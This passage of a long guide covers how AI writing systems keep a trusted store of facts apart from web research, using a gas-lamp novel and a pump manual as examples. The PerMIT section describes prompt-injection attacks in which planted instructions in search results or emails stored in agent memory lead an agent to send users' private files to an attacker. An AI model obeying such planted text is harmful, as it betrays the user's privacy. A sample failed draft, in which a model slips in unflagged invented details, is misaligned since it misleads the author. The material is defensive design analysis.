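The model doesn't need every finding at every stage. F1 is useful during planning because the model can flag the conflict as a question for the author. It has no legitimate use during drafting, since the scene can't have electric lamps, and leaving it out removes the risk that it will lead the model to add them. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu, 2026) offers some support for settling conflicts beforehand. In its tests with outdated stored facts, adding information about each fact helped models of every size but fully corrected only the larger ones. Resolving the conflict before the model had to use the facts worked for all four sizes.

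Planning is also the time to ask the model for a list of conflicts. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) found that models gave better answers from conflicting search results when prompted to reason about the conflict first, although many answers still fell short.

So a two-stage process would work as follows:

1. The model receives the canon and all the selected findings. It writes a plan for the scene, notes which findings the plan uses, and lists any conflicts or questions.
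2. The author answers the questions and removes anything unwanted from the plan.
3. The model drafts from the canon, the corrected plan and the few findings that supply texture, such as F2.

The plan needs checking because it can carry a finding into the draft. A line such as "Ned worries about the new lights" would be enough to bring the electric lamps back after the program had removed F1. Planning in a separate step also takes longer, so for a short scene the author may prefer to show the model F2 and leave out F1 from the start. Withholding all unapproved text is stricter, but it loses most of the benefit of the research.

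### Flagging the sentences that rest on a finding

When the system later retrieves the Embankment scene, the lamplighter's pole will look like an established detail of the book. If the program kept the flags that rule 5 requires, it can trace the pole back to F2 and the web page.

A good output for the template might look like this:

> Ned went along the river wall with the pole on his shoulder, and at each lamp he reached up and touched the flame to the gas. {F2} Sleet hissed on the glass. By six o'clock a yellow line ran all the way to Westminster.
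>
> *Question for the author:* According to F1, the real Embankment had electric lamps in 1878. The scene uses gas, as C1 requires. Should anyone in the book have heard of electric lighting?

The model has used the pole, flagged the sentence and kept the electric lamps out of the scene. The author can ignore the question or turn it into a subplot. A failed output can look almost as careful:

> Ned went along the river wall with the pole on his shoulder. {F2} The tall globes by the water came on by themselves at dusk, white as paper, and two of the older men had already left the trade.

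The globes are the electric lamps from F1 under another name. The model also invented a consequence, the two men who left the trade, which later chapters might have to stay consistent with. Neither sentence has a flag, and the model left no question for the author. The correct flag on the first sentence makes this slightly worse, because it suggests that the model was keeping track of what needed a flag.

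The whole scene therefore keeps its inherited web label until the author has reviewed it. The flags show the author where to look first, but a missing flag should never raise a sentence's trust level.

The program can easily confirm that every flag matches a finding in the block. It can also give a second model the draft and each finding in turn and ask which facts they share, much as Ahdritz and Kleiman did to score their summaries. This check should include F1 even if the drafting model never saw it, because that model could also know about electric lamps from its general knowledge. The check would probably catch the pole, but the globes are harder to catch because the second model has to work out what they are.

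The stored draft should keep its flags, and the program can remove them from the copy that readers see. If the author rewrites a flagged sentence, the flag should stay until the author clears it, because rewording a sentence doesn't change where the idea came from.

In the pump manual, it's safer to flag approved figures than unapproved ones. The system can require every figure to carry the number of an approved entry, such as {C4} for the maximum inlet pressure. If the model omits a flag, the system blocks publication until somebody checks the sentence. With the novel's method, an omitted flag would let the dealer's 8 bar through unnoticed.

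## Promoting a finding: what the reviewer does

The author has read the Embankment scene and likes the lamplighter's pole. As long as the pole is only a passing detail, the sentence can keep its flag and nobody has to do anything else. But if Ned defends himself with the pole in chapter twelve, its description has to stay consistent in later chapters, so the author may want to add it to the canon.

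### The procedure

Promotion takes six steps:

1. The author or the model nominates a finding, usually because a draft relies on it.
2. The model reduces the finding to one claim, worded as a possible entry in the trusted store.
3. The program shows the reviewer this claim next to the exact passage from the saved page.
4. The program adds the trusted entries on the same subject, including any that the claim contradicts.
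5. The reviewer accepts the claim, edits it, rejects it or leaves it as background.
6. The program logs the exact text, the decision, the reviewer's name, the time and a short reason.

Few findings need nominating. *Canon and Worldbuilding Management* lists over-detailed canon among the common mistakes, because every extra fact constrains later chapters.

The second step involves rewriting the finding so that it makes sense on its own. "He carried a long pole with a small flame at its tip" would make a poor entry, because a year later nobody would know who "he" was. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes how a model can do the rewriting. The model splits each sentence into single claims, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing times and causes, adds any context the claim takes for granted, and checks that the result is concrete enough to verify.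 The sentence about the pole might become "In the 1870s, London lamplighters carried a long pole with a small flame at its tip."

The model has added a decade and a city, and a wrong guess about either would look as if it came from the source. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this by copying claims word for word, so that it checks what the text asserted. A promotion screen can show both versions and highlight the words the model added.

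### What to put in front of the reviewer

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the claim beside it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with linked sources. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. The model that judged whether pages supported the claims counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates may be a little higher. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

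Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. Thirty per cent of the answers were wrong. As supporting material, each person saw either the whole article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or another model's explanation of the answer.

| Material shown | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
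|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it, because with 30 per cent wrong answers

share caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

Overall accuracy hardly differed, but people who read an explanation accepted almost everything, including most of the wrong answers. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more balanced explanation would probably do less harm. People who saw the paragraphs, however, rejected more of the correct answers. For answers that summarised several points, people made better judgements with the whole article than with the explanation.

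A promotion screen should show the passage and a few sentences around it, with a link to the full saved page. The model's argument can still be useful, for example by pointing to a model number on the dealer's page, but the program should show it only after the reviewer has recorded a first decision.

### The four decisions

| Decision | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Copies the exact text into the trusted store and links it to the finding | Lamplighters carry a long pole with a small flame |
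| Edit | Shows the new wording beside the passage again and asks for confirmation | The author makes it a brass pole |
| Reject | Keeps the finding on file with the reason, so that it doesn't come back | Electric lamps on the Embankment |
| Leave as background | Keeps the finding available for drafting, without authority | How the river smelled in winter |

An edit can remove the support for a claim. No source mentions brass, but the novel's author can decide on that detail, and the log should then name the author as the source of the word. An edited figure in the pump manual needs its own supporting document.

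If the reviewer does nothing, the finding stays a proposal. *Compiled Memory* (2026) uses a similar default in an automated system, where a candidate goes to review if the checking model fails.

### Why approval covers one claim and its exact text

An author thinking about the fight in chapter twelve may approve a proposal that describes the pole but also mentions electric lamps, much like the note about Ned's lost round. *Decomposed Entailment* explains why to check claims one at a time: correct material around an error makes the error harder to notice. Approving both claims together also leaves an unclear record, because a reason such as "good detail" could refer to either one.

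The program should copy the approved text exactly and never ask the model to write it out again. If the engineer approves "The maximum inlet pressure is 6 bar at 20 °C" and the model saves "The maximum inlet pressure is 6 bar", the entry has lost its temperature condition. Any change to the approved text, even a small one, becomes a new proposal.

### The research memo

For a question that takes more than one source to answer, the reviewer needs a summary. *Research and Verification for Creative Work*, a companion to the guide on canon, sets out a research memo in eight parts. It recommends two to five lines for the answer and two to five citations, to keep researchers from handing over everything they found. For the Embankment, a memo could read:

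| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the Victoria Embankment have electric lamps in the winter of 1878? |
| Short answer | Yes. Arc lamps alternated with the gas lamps as a trial. Gas returned in 1884 because electricity cost too much. |
| Certainty | Corroborated. Two sources from 1879 agree with a later chronology. |
| Citations | The 1879 guidebook, *The Graphic* of 4 January 1879, Grace's Guide |
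| Caveats | This is the real London. Web pages disagree about when the city first had electric street lighting. |
| Creative implications | Cost could explain why the novel's London keeps gas. The canon rules out electric lamps in the scene. |
| Neutral phrasing | "The lamps burned all along the river wall." |
| Handoffs | The author, because the answer contradicts the canon |

The guide has four certainty levels, which it calls "posture", and advises writers how to treat each one in the story.

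| Level | Meaning | Treatment in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | Several reliable sources agree | State it directly |
| Plausible | One good source, or a reasonable extension of known facts | Hedge lightly, as in "thought to have been" |
| Disputed | Sources conflict | Let people in the story disagree about it |
| Uncorroborated | No source found | Use neutral wording and consider the harm if it's wrong |

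The reviewer assigns a level to each claim, not to a whole subject. For example, the lamps on the Embankment in 1878 are corroborated, but the date of London's first electric street lighting is disputed.

The guide's standard for corroboration is too weak. It allows Wikipedia plus one other source, and the wrong release year for the Casio watch would have met that standard. The reviewer should therefore count only independent sources.

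The treatments also assume a story set in the real past. The guide's sample memo covers whether Victorian London had electric street lights, and it rates the answer, yes from 1878, as corroborated. Its suggested neutral phrasing begins "The occasional hum of electric lamps marked the newer districts", which would contradict the gas-lamp canon.

### The author and the lamps

The memo's evidence for the lamps is good, so the author only has to decide whether they should exist in the novel's London. The author rejects the finding because the plot needs a lamplighter on the Embankment that night. The log entry might read, "Rejected for this novel. True of the real London, but the streets here have only gas until 1890." Recording the reason means that someone who finds the rejection two years later won't mistake it for a factual error and reverse it.

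The author could also use part of the finding without accepting it. An edited claim such as "In 1878 an engineer offered to light the Embankment by electricity, and the city refused" fits the canon and gives Ned something to worry about.

### The engineer and the pressure limit

An engineer can't settle the pump's pressure limit by preferring one figure. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) discusses a robot that asked users to confirm a change before it updated its memory, and notes that the confirmation corrected the stored record but didn't establish whether an outside claim was true. Correcting the record is enough for a novel, but an engineer's click doesn't prove that a figure in the manual is right.

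The engineer asks whether the finding is true of this pump and which document shows it. The approved specification lists 6 bar and the dealer's page lists 8. Since the specification might contain a typing error, the engineer has to check the original source for the figure, such as the manufacturer's signed pressure-test report. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), which concerns checking images against facts about the world, counts a source for or against a claim only if it matches the thing, the property and the context, so a page about a related product family doesn't qualify. The pressure-test report must therefore cover the current version of the pump, the maximum inlet pressure rather than the outlet or test pressure, and the same operating conditions.

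If the report gives 6 bar, the engineer rejects the dealer's figure and logs that it belongs to the previous version. If the report gives 8 bar, the engineer corrects the specification and cites the report as the source. The engineer logs the dealer's page only as the reason for the check because, although the page was right, the company shouldn't base a safety figure on a page it doesn't control.

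There may be no report for the current version. The craft guide on research treats an unsupported safety claim as high risk and tells writers not to proceed until someone has resolved it. For the manual, that means holding back the page, even if that delays printing.

### When a finding would change an existing entry

Some systems replace old facts automatically. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) includes a fallback rule under which a new fact that contradicts a stored one replaces it as the current truth. That suits an assistant that tracks where somebody works. For the novel, the rule would have recorded electric lamps on the Embankment as fact as soon as the system read about them.

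*Canon and Worldbuilding Management* has a blunt rule for conflicts, "Never silently overwrite", and a procedure to go with it. The writer records both versions, works out what depends on each, decides which is canon, updates everything the decision affects, and archives the version that lost. Suppose the author decides after all that a short electric trial would make a better story. The record could look like this:

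| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current version | Until 1890 London's streets have only gas lamps. |
| Proposed version | As above, except for a trial of electric lamps on the Embankment in 1878. |
| Sources | The author's original decision; the research memo |
| Depends on the current version | Ned's round; the winter scene; chapter nine, where the gas fails and the riverside goes dark |
| Depends on the proposed version | A planned subplot about Ned's job |
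| Resolution | Proposed version accepted, because the subplot gives Ned a reason to leave London |
| Updates needed | Move Ned's round; rewrite the winter scene; decide whether the electric lamps stay lit in chapter nine |

A program would probably miss chapter nine, because the chapter never mentions electric lamps and a search for the term finds nothing. The provenance records may not help either. If the system loads the whole canon for every scene, the gas-lamp entry is recorded as a parent of every scene in the book. A model can suggest which chapters to reread, but the author should go through the list before deciding, since what looked like a one-sentence change may mean rewriting three chapters.

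The old entry should stay in force until the updates are ready. Otherwise the model may draft one chapter under the new rule while the next still follows the old one.

### How carefully people check

This procedure assumes that the reviewer reads the passage. Color cues are one way to encourage that. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such cues at the University of the Arts London. They asked 26 creative professionals, including screenwriters, journalists and game designers, to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person used two versions of the assistant for 20 minutes each. Both versions gave numbered citations that opened the source. One version also underlined every quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely its wording matched the source, and clicking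 a quote opened the document at the right place.

With the underlines, people hovered over citations 21.35 times on average, compared with 3.46 times without them. The increase came entirely from hovers on the underlines, which the other version didn't have. They accounted for 525 of the 555 hovers, while hovers on the numbered citations fell to about 1.2 per person. The average number of sources people opened rose from 1.77 to 2.58, which could easily be chance. Only visits shorter than 30 seconds became significantly more common. Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, although both versions used the same model and documents. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

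The cues worked well. Of 1,340 quotes, 84 had a yellow or red underline, and a manual check found that 79 of these were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up. Low-confidence underlines also attracted far more hovers each than green ones. But green meant only that the words were in the document. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, makes the same point about an audit that found most of its quoted passages on the original pages, which confirmed that the words were there but not that they were correct. A promotion screen should therefore show "these words are on the saved page" without the green tick.

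People can also be confident when they are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants resolved the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the difference must be repair time.

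Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, which supports having an engineer approve the pressure limit. A visible failure may also have made participants briefly more attentive. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a long run of good proposals leaves reviewers less prepared to catch a wrong one.

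That is the worry behind *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding tool approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove fatigue. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

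The best field evidence comes from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the same data and found no decline in four measures of how informative the comments were, which further weakens the case for fatigue.

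Many people don't open sources even when the sources are fresh. In Ouyang and Narechania's study of 12 students, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), hover and click rates on references stayed below 25 per cent for all nine AI systems tested. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), over-reliance on the chatbot persisted even though 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool.

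Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else look at long runs of approvals. A novelist working alone can't do either, but can keep review sessions short and do without an "accept all" button. Sending the reviewer fewer claims is probably the most effective measure.

### What to review

If the system makes 40 lookups for a chapter and each yields 3 claims, reviewing all 120 at 2 minutes each takes 4 hours, and few authors will do that more than once. If the chapter relies on only a tenth of the claims, reviewing those 12 takes 24 minutes. The 2-minute figure is a guess. People in the study by Irons and colleagues needed about 33 seconds with three paragraphs, but they didn't have to compare the answer with a canon or write down a reason.

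Researchers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) wanted a similar division, in which they would check the citations critical to a paper and leave the less important ones to AI.

The other 108 claims may well contain mistakes. When Möller had a model recheck 300 web pages that the audit had ranked low priority, it found possible problems on 100. The sample deliberately favoured risky pages, so the overall share is probably lower. In a writing system, unreviewed claims do little harm while they stay in the research store. The danger comes from claims that the chapter relies on without a flag, like the white globes in the failed draft, because they never reach the reviewer's list.

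The 12 claims don't all deserve the same 2 minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of how long checking is worthwhile. It assumes that the chance of still having missed a mistake falls exponentially as the reviewer keeps looking. Applied to a single claim, it gives:

threshold = search time / (cost of a missed mistake − cost of fixing it now)

best checking time = search time × ln(chance of a mistake / threshold)

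Search time is the average time it takes to find a mistake when there is one, and all losses are measured in minutes. If the chance of a mistake is below the threshold, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

Suppose the search time is 2 minutes, a repair takes 3 minutes, and the claim has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If a wrong detail about the pole would later take the novelist 30 minutes to deal with, the threshold is 7.4 per cent and the best checking time is about 36 seconds. If a wrong pressure limit would take the pump company 5,000 minutes to deal with, the threshold is 0.04 per cent and the engineer should spend about 11 minutes checking it. These figures are invented, and harm to an injured customer can't sensibly be measured in minutes, but the gap between 36 seconds and 11 minutes shows how poorly a flat rate fits.

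The reviewer has to estimate the chance of a mistake, and it's safer to guess too high. When the error rate is well above the threshold, underestimating it tenfold leads to almost five times as much loss as overestimating it tenfold. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. One given an error rate ten times too low checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none.

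## Deciding which promotions can be automated

Review takes only 24 minutes per chapter, but every chapter needs it, and authors may stop doing it. In the guide *LLM Wiki* (April 2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the maintenance grows faster than the value. A language model doesn't get bored and can update 15 files in one pass.

This objection is serious because if the author stops reviewing after chapter five, the canon will lack later events, and the model will draft chapter nine from old facts and its own guesses. Imperfect automation could work better than a careful review procedure that the author doesn't follow.

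### Letting the model keep the store

Karpathy's design has three layers. The user collects raw sources, which the model reads but never changes. The model uses them to write and maintain a wiki of linked pages. A rules file, which the user and the model revise together, describes how to structure the pages and what to do when the user adds a source.

When a user adds a source, the model may update 10 to 15 wiki pages and note where the source contradicts them. A good answer to a user's question can also become a new page. The model periodically checks the wiki for contradictions, outdated claims and pages that nothing links to. Karpathy says he prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries and check the updates, but the guide also allows users to add many at once with less supervision. In both cases, the model writes the pages without waiting for formal approval.

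Much of this work isn't promotion and can safely be automated. WikiLoom, a program inspired by the guide, scores each possible link between pages from 0 to 100. It inserts links that score 85 or more, flagging any below 95, and holds those from 70 to 84 for a person to review. It also saves each change in a version history. A wrong link wastes a reader's click, and anyone can remove it.

Promoting facts is harder to automate. In the gas-lamp novel, the author's notes and a history of street lighting would both be raw sources, and the model would combine them on one page about lamps. The guide has no separate status for facts the author has decided. The author could add one to the rules file, but the model would have to apply it correctly at every update.

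Commenters on Karpathy's guide who had built similar systems raised related problems. lidorshimoni asked how to stop invented details from slowly becoming the wiki's "ground truth", and suggested tying claims to direct quotations from the raw sources. distorx, who had run a wiki of more than 4,000 topics for about six months, said the biggest failure was drift, where the model updates one page but misses others that refer to it. alfadur7 uses one instance of the model to write and a separate one to review.

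The most useful reply for canon came from hmbseaotter, whose system sorts contradictions into three levels. It allows soft contradictions and mismatches of scope, with an explanation, but a hard contradiction stops the run until a person resolves it. An ordinary script enforces the stop by searching the pages for unresolved cases, so the model can't override it. But the model still assigns the level. It could reasonably classify the 1878 lamps as a mismatch of scope, since they stood in the real London. The system would then let them in with a note, which would be fine in a research store but wrong in the canon.

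*Ingest*, a set of reading notes on the guide, makes the more basic criticism that naming the layers doesn't give the system a way to judge when an update is good. It also argues that some material should wait for triage or promotion before it joins the permanent collection.

Repeated rewriting by AI models damages documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of work. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted 25 per cent of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, scored 97 per cent for similarity to the original after the first round trip and 81 per cent after the tenth. Newer models probably do better, and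 some of the test's edits, such as splitting a ledger into several files and merging them again, are more drastic than adding a paragraph to a wiki page. But a canon lasts for years, so even a small loss per rewrite matters.

Errors can also survive without anyone supporting them. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found this in simulations where models wrote new articles from earlier ones. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes an automated remedy called an "Error Book". The system records recurring mistakes, works out their causes, turns them into rules for later pages and repairs the affected pages. It can find unsupported claims and pages that contradict each other. In the novel, it might detect the conflict between gas and electric lamps, but the author would still have to decide which to keep.

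### How PerMIT's gate works

PerMIT, the memory design by Jiang and colleagues mentioned earlier, restricts what untrusted material can do and reduces the remaining risk to one kind of decision. The builder can then choose whether a person, a model or both should make it. An example from the paper, slightly simplified, shows the steps:

1. An agent searches the web for a user's dentist. One result contains a planted instruction to forward the user's saved files to a stranger. PerMIT stores the results as untrusted, and the main model receives only an acknowledgement.
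2. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted store. The main model receives an opaque reference, which looks the same whether the search found the number, the planted instruction or nothing.
3. The main model asks to send an email with that reference as its text. This opens the gate, which shows the reviewer the exact text behind the reference, its source and the user's request.
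4. If the text is the planted instruction, the reviewer rejects it and no email goes out. If it is the phone number, the reviewer accepts it. The system then saves a trusted copy and sends exactly the text that the reviewer saw.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. One is *action integrity*, which means that any value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or the exact text a reviewer accepted for that tool. The proof assumes that labels record the true route, stored items never change, and the gate displays them faithfully. It also assumes that each acceptance reflects what the user wants, an assumption that a careless person or a mistaken model can easily violate.

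The *reasoning integrity* theorem compares two runs with the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but different untrusted content. If the gate shows the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the main model behaves identically. Untrusted content can therefore influence the model only through what passes the gate. The theorem holds even if the decisions are wrong.

The proof checker Lean verified both theorems for the core of the single-user design. This doesn't prove that a working program follows the design. Jiang and colleagues also note that "trust" here means provenance and authorisation, not truth. If the engineer accepts the dealer's figure of 8 bar, the manual will be wrong even though both guarantees hold.

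An acceptance also applies to a value and a tool, regardless of what the value is used for. If the engineer approves "8 bar" as the pump's outlet pressure, the model could later reuse it as the maximum inlet pressure without another approval. For a manual, the engineer should therefore approve a whole statement that names the pump version and the quantity.

### What the verifier added

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks in which a malicious email enters an agent's memory. A later request about a topic such as health or money triggers the attack, and the agent sends private information to the attacker. Without a defence, attack success rates varied widely by model and memory system, from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to as much as 80 per cent for Kimi K2.5. The table gives the range across four main models with PerMIT. The usefulness score is a harmonic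 mean over seven memory abilities, so a failure in any one lowers it sharply.

| Who decides at the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless items refused | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the gate accepts everything | 0–10% | None | 86–96 |
| An ideal user who is always right | 0% | 0% | 86–96 |
| The main model itself | 0% | 9–14% | 79–90 |
| A small model (Qwen-3.5-2B) | 0% | 17–26% | 67–80 |
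| A slightly larger one (Qwen-3.5-4B) | 0% | 8–32% | 50–80 |

In the first row, the gate accepted everything, yet at most a tenth of the attacks got through. The structure blocked the rest, so the verifiers had few left to catch, which makes the zeros in the rows below less impressive. The attacker also didn't adapt the emails to the verifiers. The result supports the design, but it is only weak evidence about whether a model would reject a plausible false fact.

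A model that checked its own agent's requests rejected about one in ten harmless items, and a small verifier sometimes rejected almost a third. These errors are tolerable in a writing system if rejected findings stay in the research store and someone can still promote them to the trusted store.

### When many users confirm the same item

PerMIT also has a shared tier. Once ten users have accepted an entry for the same tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can use it without opening the gate. A qualifying rejection freezes the entry's promotion and starts a panel of up to 31 later users who need the entry. PerMIT clears the entry if 20 of them accept it and removes it if 12 reject it.

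Jiang and colleagues calculate a ceiling on the risk that a bad entry gets confirmed. Suppose an honest reviewer catches a bad entry 60 per cent of the time, and an attacker controls two of the ten accounts and one of the panel seats. The entry can succeed if the eight honest users all miss it, or if at least 19 of the 30 honest panel members accept it:

ceiling = 0.4⁸ + chance that at least 19 of 30 accept = 0.07% + 0.83% = 0.9%

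Requiring more than ten confirmations barely helps, because it shrinks only the first term. Reviewer quality matters far more. If reviewers catch only half of the bad entries, the same formula gives about 10 per cent.

Across five billion simulated attempts, no attack strategy exceeded the ceiling. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the number of required approvals per user by 2.36, or 38 per cent. These simulations check the protocol's arithmetic. They can't show how accurate real reviewers would be, because reviewer accuracy was an input.

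In a live test, up to 90 agents built a shared knowledge base for telecoms support without human involvement. None of the 12 planted instructions became community-confirmed. The next table shows what share of a new set of tasks fresh agents completed using the knowledge from 90 agents.

| Model | No shared knowledge | Confirmed entries only | All entries, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 80% | 88% |
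| Kimi K2.5 | 79% | 89% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 96% | 97% | 100% |

Sharing clearly helped two of the three models, but models scored at least as well with unfiltered entries as with filtered ones. Jiang and colleagues didn't test that difference statistically, and the unfiltered sets contained more entries. Still, the filter probably excluded some useful knowledge, so its value depends on how much bad material comes in. In a banking test, where agents could already look up the answers, the shared knowledge made no detectable difference.

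The protocol also needs a large community. With only 12 agents, the panel could never reach a verdict, and most writing teams are smaller than that.

### What carries over to writing

Users can save each other work by confirming public facts. If ten novelists who share a research store confirm that the Embankment had electric lamps in 1878, an eleventh may not need to check. But however many confirm it, the lamps still don't belong in the gas-lamp novel, because its author has ruled them out. Shared confirmations should therefore stay in the research store, as a note that others have checked the source.

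A vote can settle a fictional fact if the voters jointly hold the author's powers, as the writers of a shared world might. Their vote counts because they have the right to decide, so the calculation about catching errors doesn't apply. If ten technicians report that the pump's limit is 8 bar, the engineer has a good reason to investigate, but the technicians can't approve the figure. Under Louck's rule, they wouldn't even count as independent if they all read the same dealer's page.

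Opaque references suit the manual better than the novel. The model can write "Maximum inlet pressure: {C4}" and a program can insert the approved value without showing the model the dealer's figure. But the novelist wants the model to read and use the details about the lamplighter's pole. Once unapproved text is in the model's input, reasoning integrity no longer applies, but the gate can still control what enters the canon.

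### How accurate are automated checkers?

A model verifier for promotions mostly has to judge whether a passage supports a claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a system that combines three models on 29,320 such questions with human answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 79.5 per cent, level with the best published checker. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they published its individual verdicts so that others can check the score.

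Each of the two cheaper models in the system, used alone, accepted about 89 per cent of the supported claims but caught only about 67 per cent of the unsupported ones. Relying on either model alone would let through about a third of the unsupported claims, which is far too many for a trusted store.

The two were much more reliable when both were confident that a claim was supported. This happened for 20 per cent of the claims, and they were right 98.7 per cent of the time. That figure overstates their reliability because 78 per cent of all the claims were supported. The counts imply that the double check accepted about 26 per cent of the supported claims and 1.1 per cent of the unsupported ones. In a queue of 90 good proposals and 10 bad ones, it would approve about 23 good ones, and it would let a bad one through roughly once in nine such queues. The reviewer would still have about 77 proposals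 to read.

That's a useful saving for low-risk claims, if the builder's own claims resemble those in the test. But the check only compares a claim with a passage, so the claim about the 1878 lamps and the dealer's figure of 8 bar would both pass easily.

Checking whether a claim is true in the world is harder, and the results depend heavily on the evidence given to the model. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. Web search improved the results only moderately. Supplying PolitiFact's own summaries raised the average score by 233 per cent, which is less surprising than it sounds because PolitiFact had also judged the claims. For a manual, the checker should be given the signed test report instead of having to search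 the web for the answer.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A second opinion is less useful if it comes from a model that makes the same mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. On average, they accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models', even after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated an identical or compatible error 79 per cent of the time.

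Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then examine the image for that detail without seeing either answer. A writing system could similarly have the checker answer "Does this page give the limit for the inlet or the outlet?" before showing it the proposed claim. No one has tested whether this works as well for text.

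The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to have a different model do the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained most from checking solutions written by a different model family and least from checking their own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that mistakes in mathematics were easier to catch when a weaker model had made them, so a stronger writing model may leave errors that are harder to find.

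In contrast, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from a different or larger auditor. The researchers gave small open models 300 real claims with fixed evidence. Some models proposed findings, and an auditor checked each one. The verdicts were correct 77 to 81 per cent of the time, whichever model was the auditor. Using an auditor from another model family didn't make the verdicts more independent of a single model's judgement. A larger model working alone was right on fewer claims than a smaller one (156 against 186), mainly because it declined to decide more often.

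Adding more judges gives less protection than it appears to, because models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges shared so many errors that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three larger models judged 84 cases that a cheap checking model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

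This weakens PerMIT's ceiling if models do the confirming. If eight approvals were equivalent to only two independent ones, the first term in the formula would rise from 0.07 per cent to 0.4², or 16 per cent. This roughly illustrates why ten approvals from similar models shouldn't count as ten independent approvals.

*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking "accept" decisions against sources when the judges are likely to make the same errors. A builder can go further by requiring an exact quotation from the saved page for every automatic approval, which stops a panel of models from approving a claim from memory alone.

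### Choosing what to automate

A promotion can be automated only if the author has authorized it, however accurate the checker is. The author can authorize some promotions in advance by setting a rule, such as accepting any hand tool used by lamplighters that contradicts nothing in the canon. The author has then made the decision, even though nobody has read the individual entry. A program should apply the rule, because the model has no permission to write to the canon. The program should also record which rule admitted each entry, so that the author can withdraw all the entries admitted under a rule at once. A model will still have to judge whether a finding fits the rule, so the rule should be narrow.

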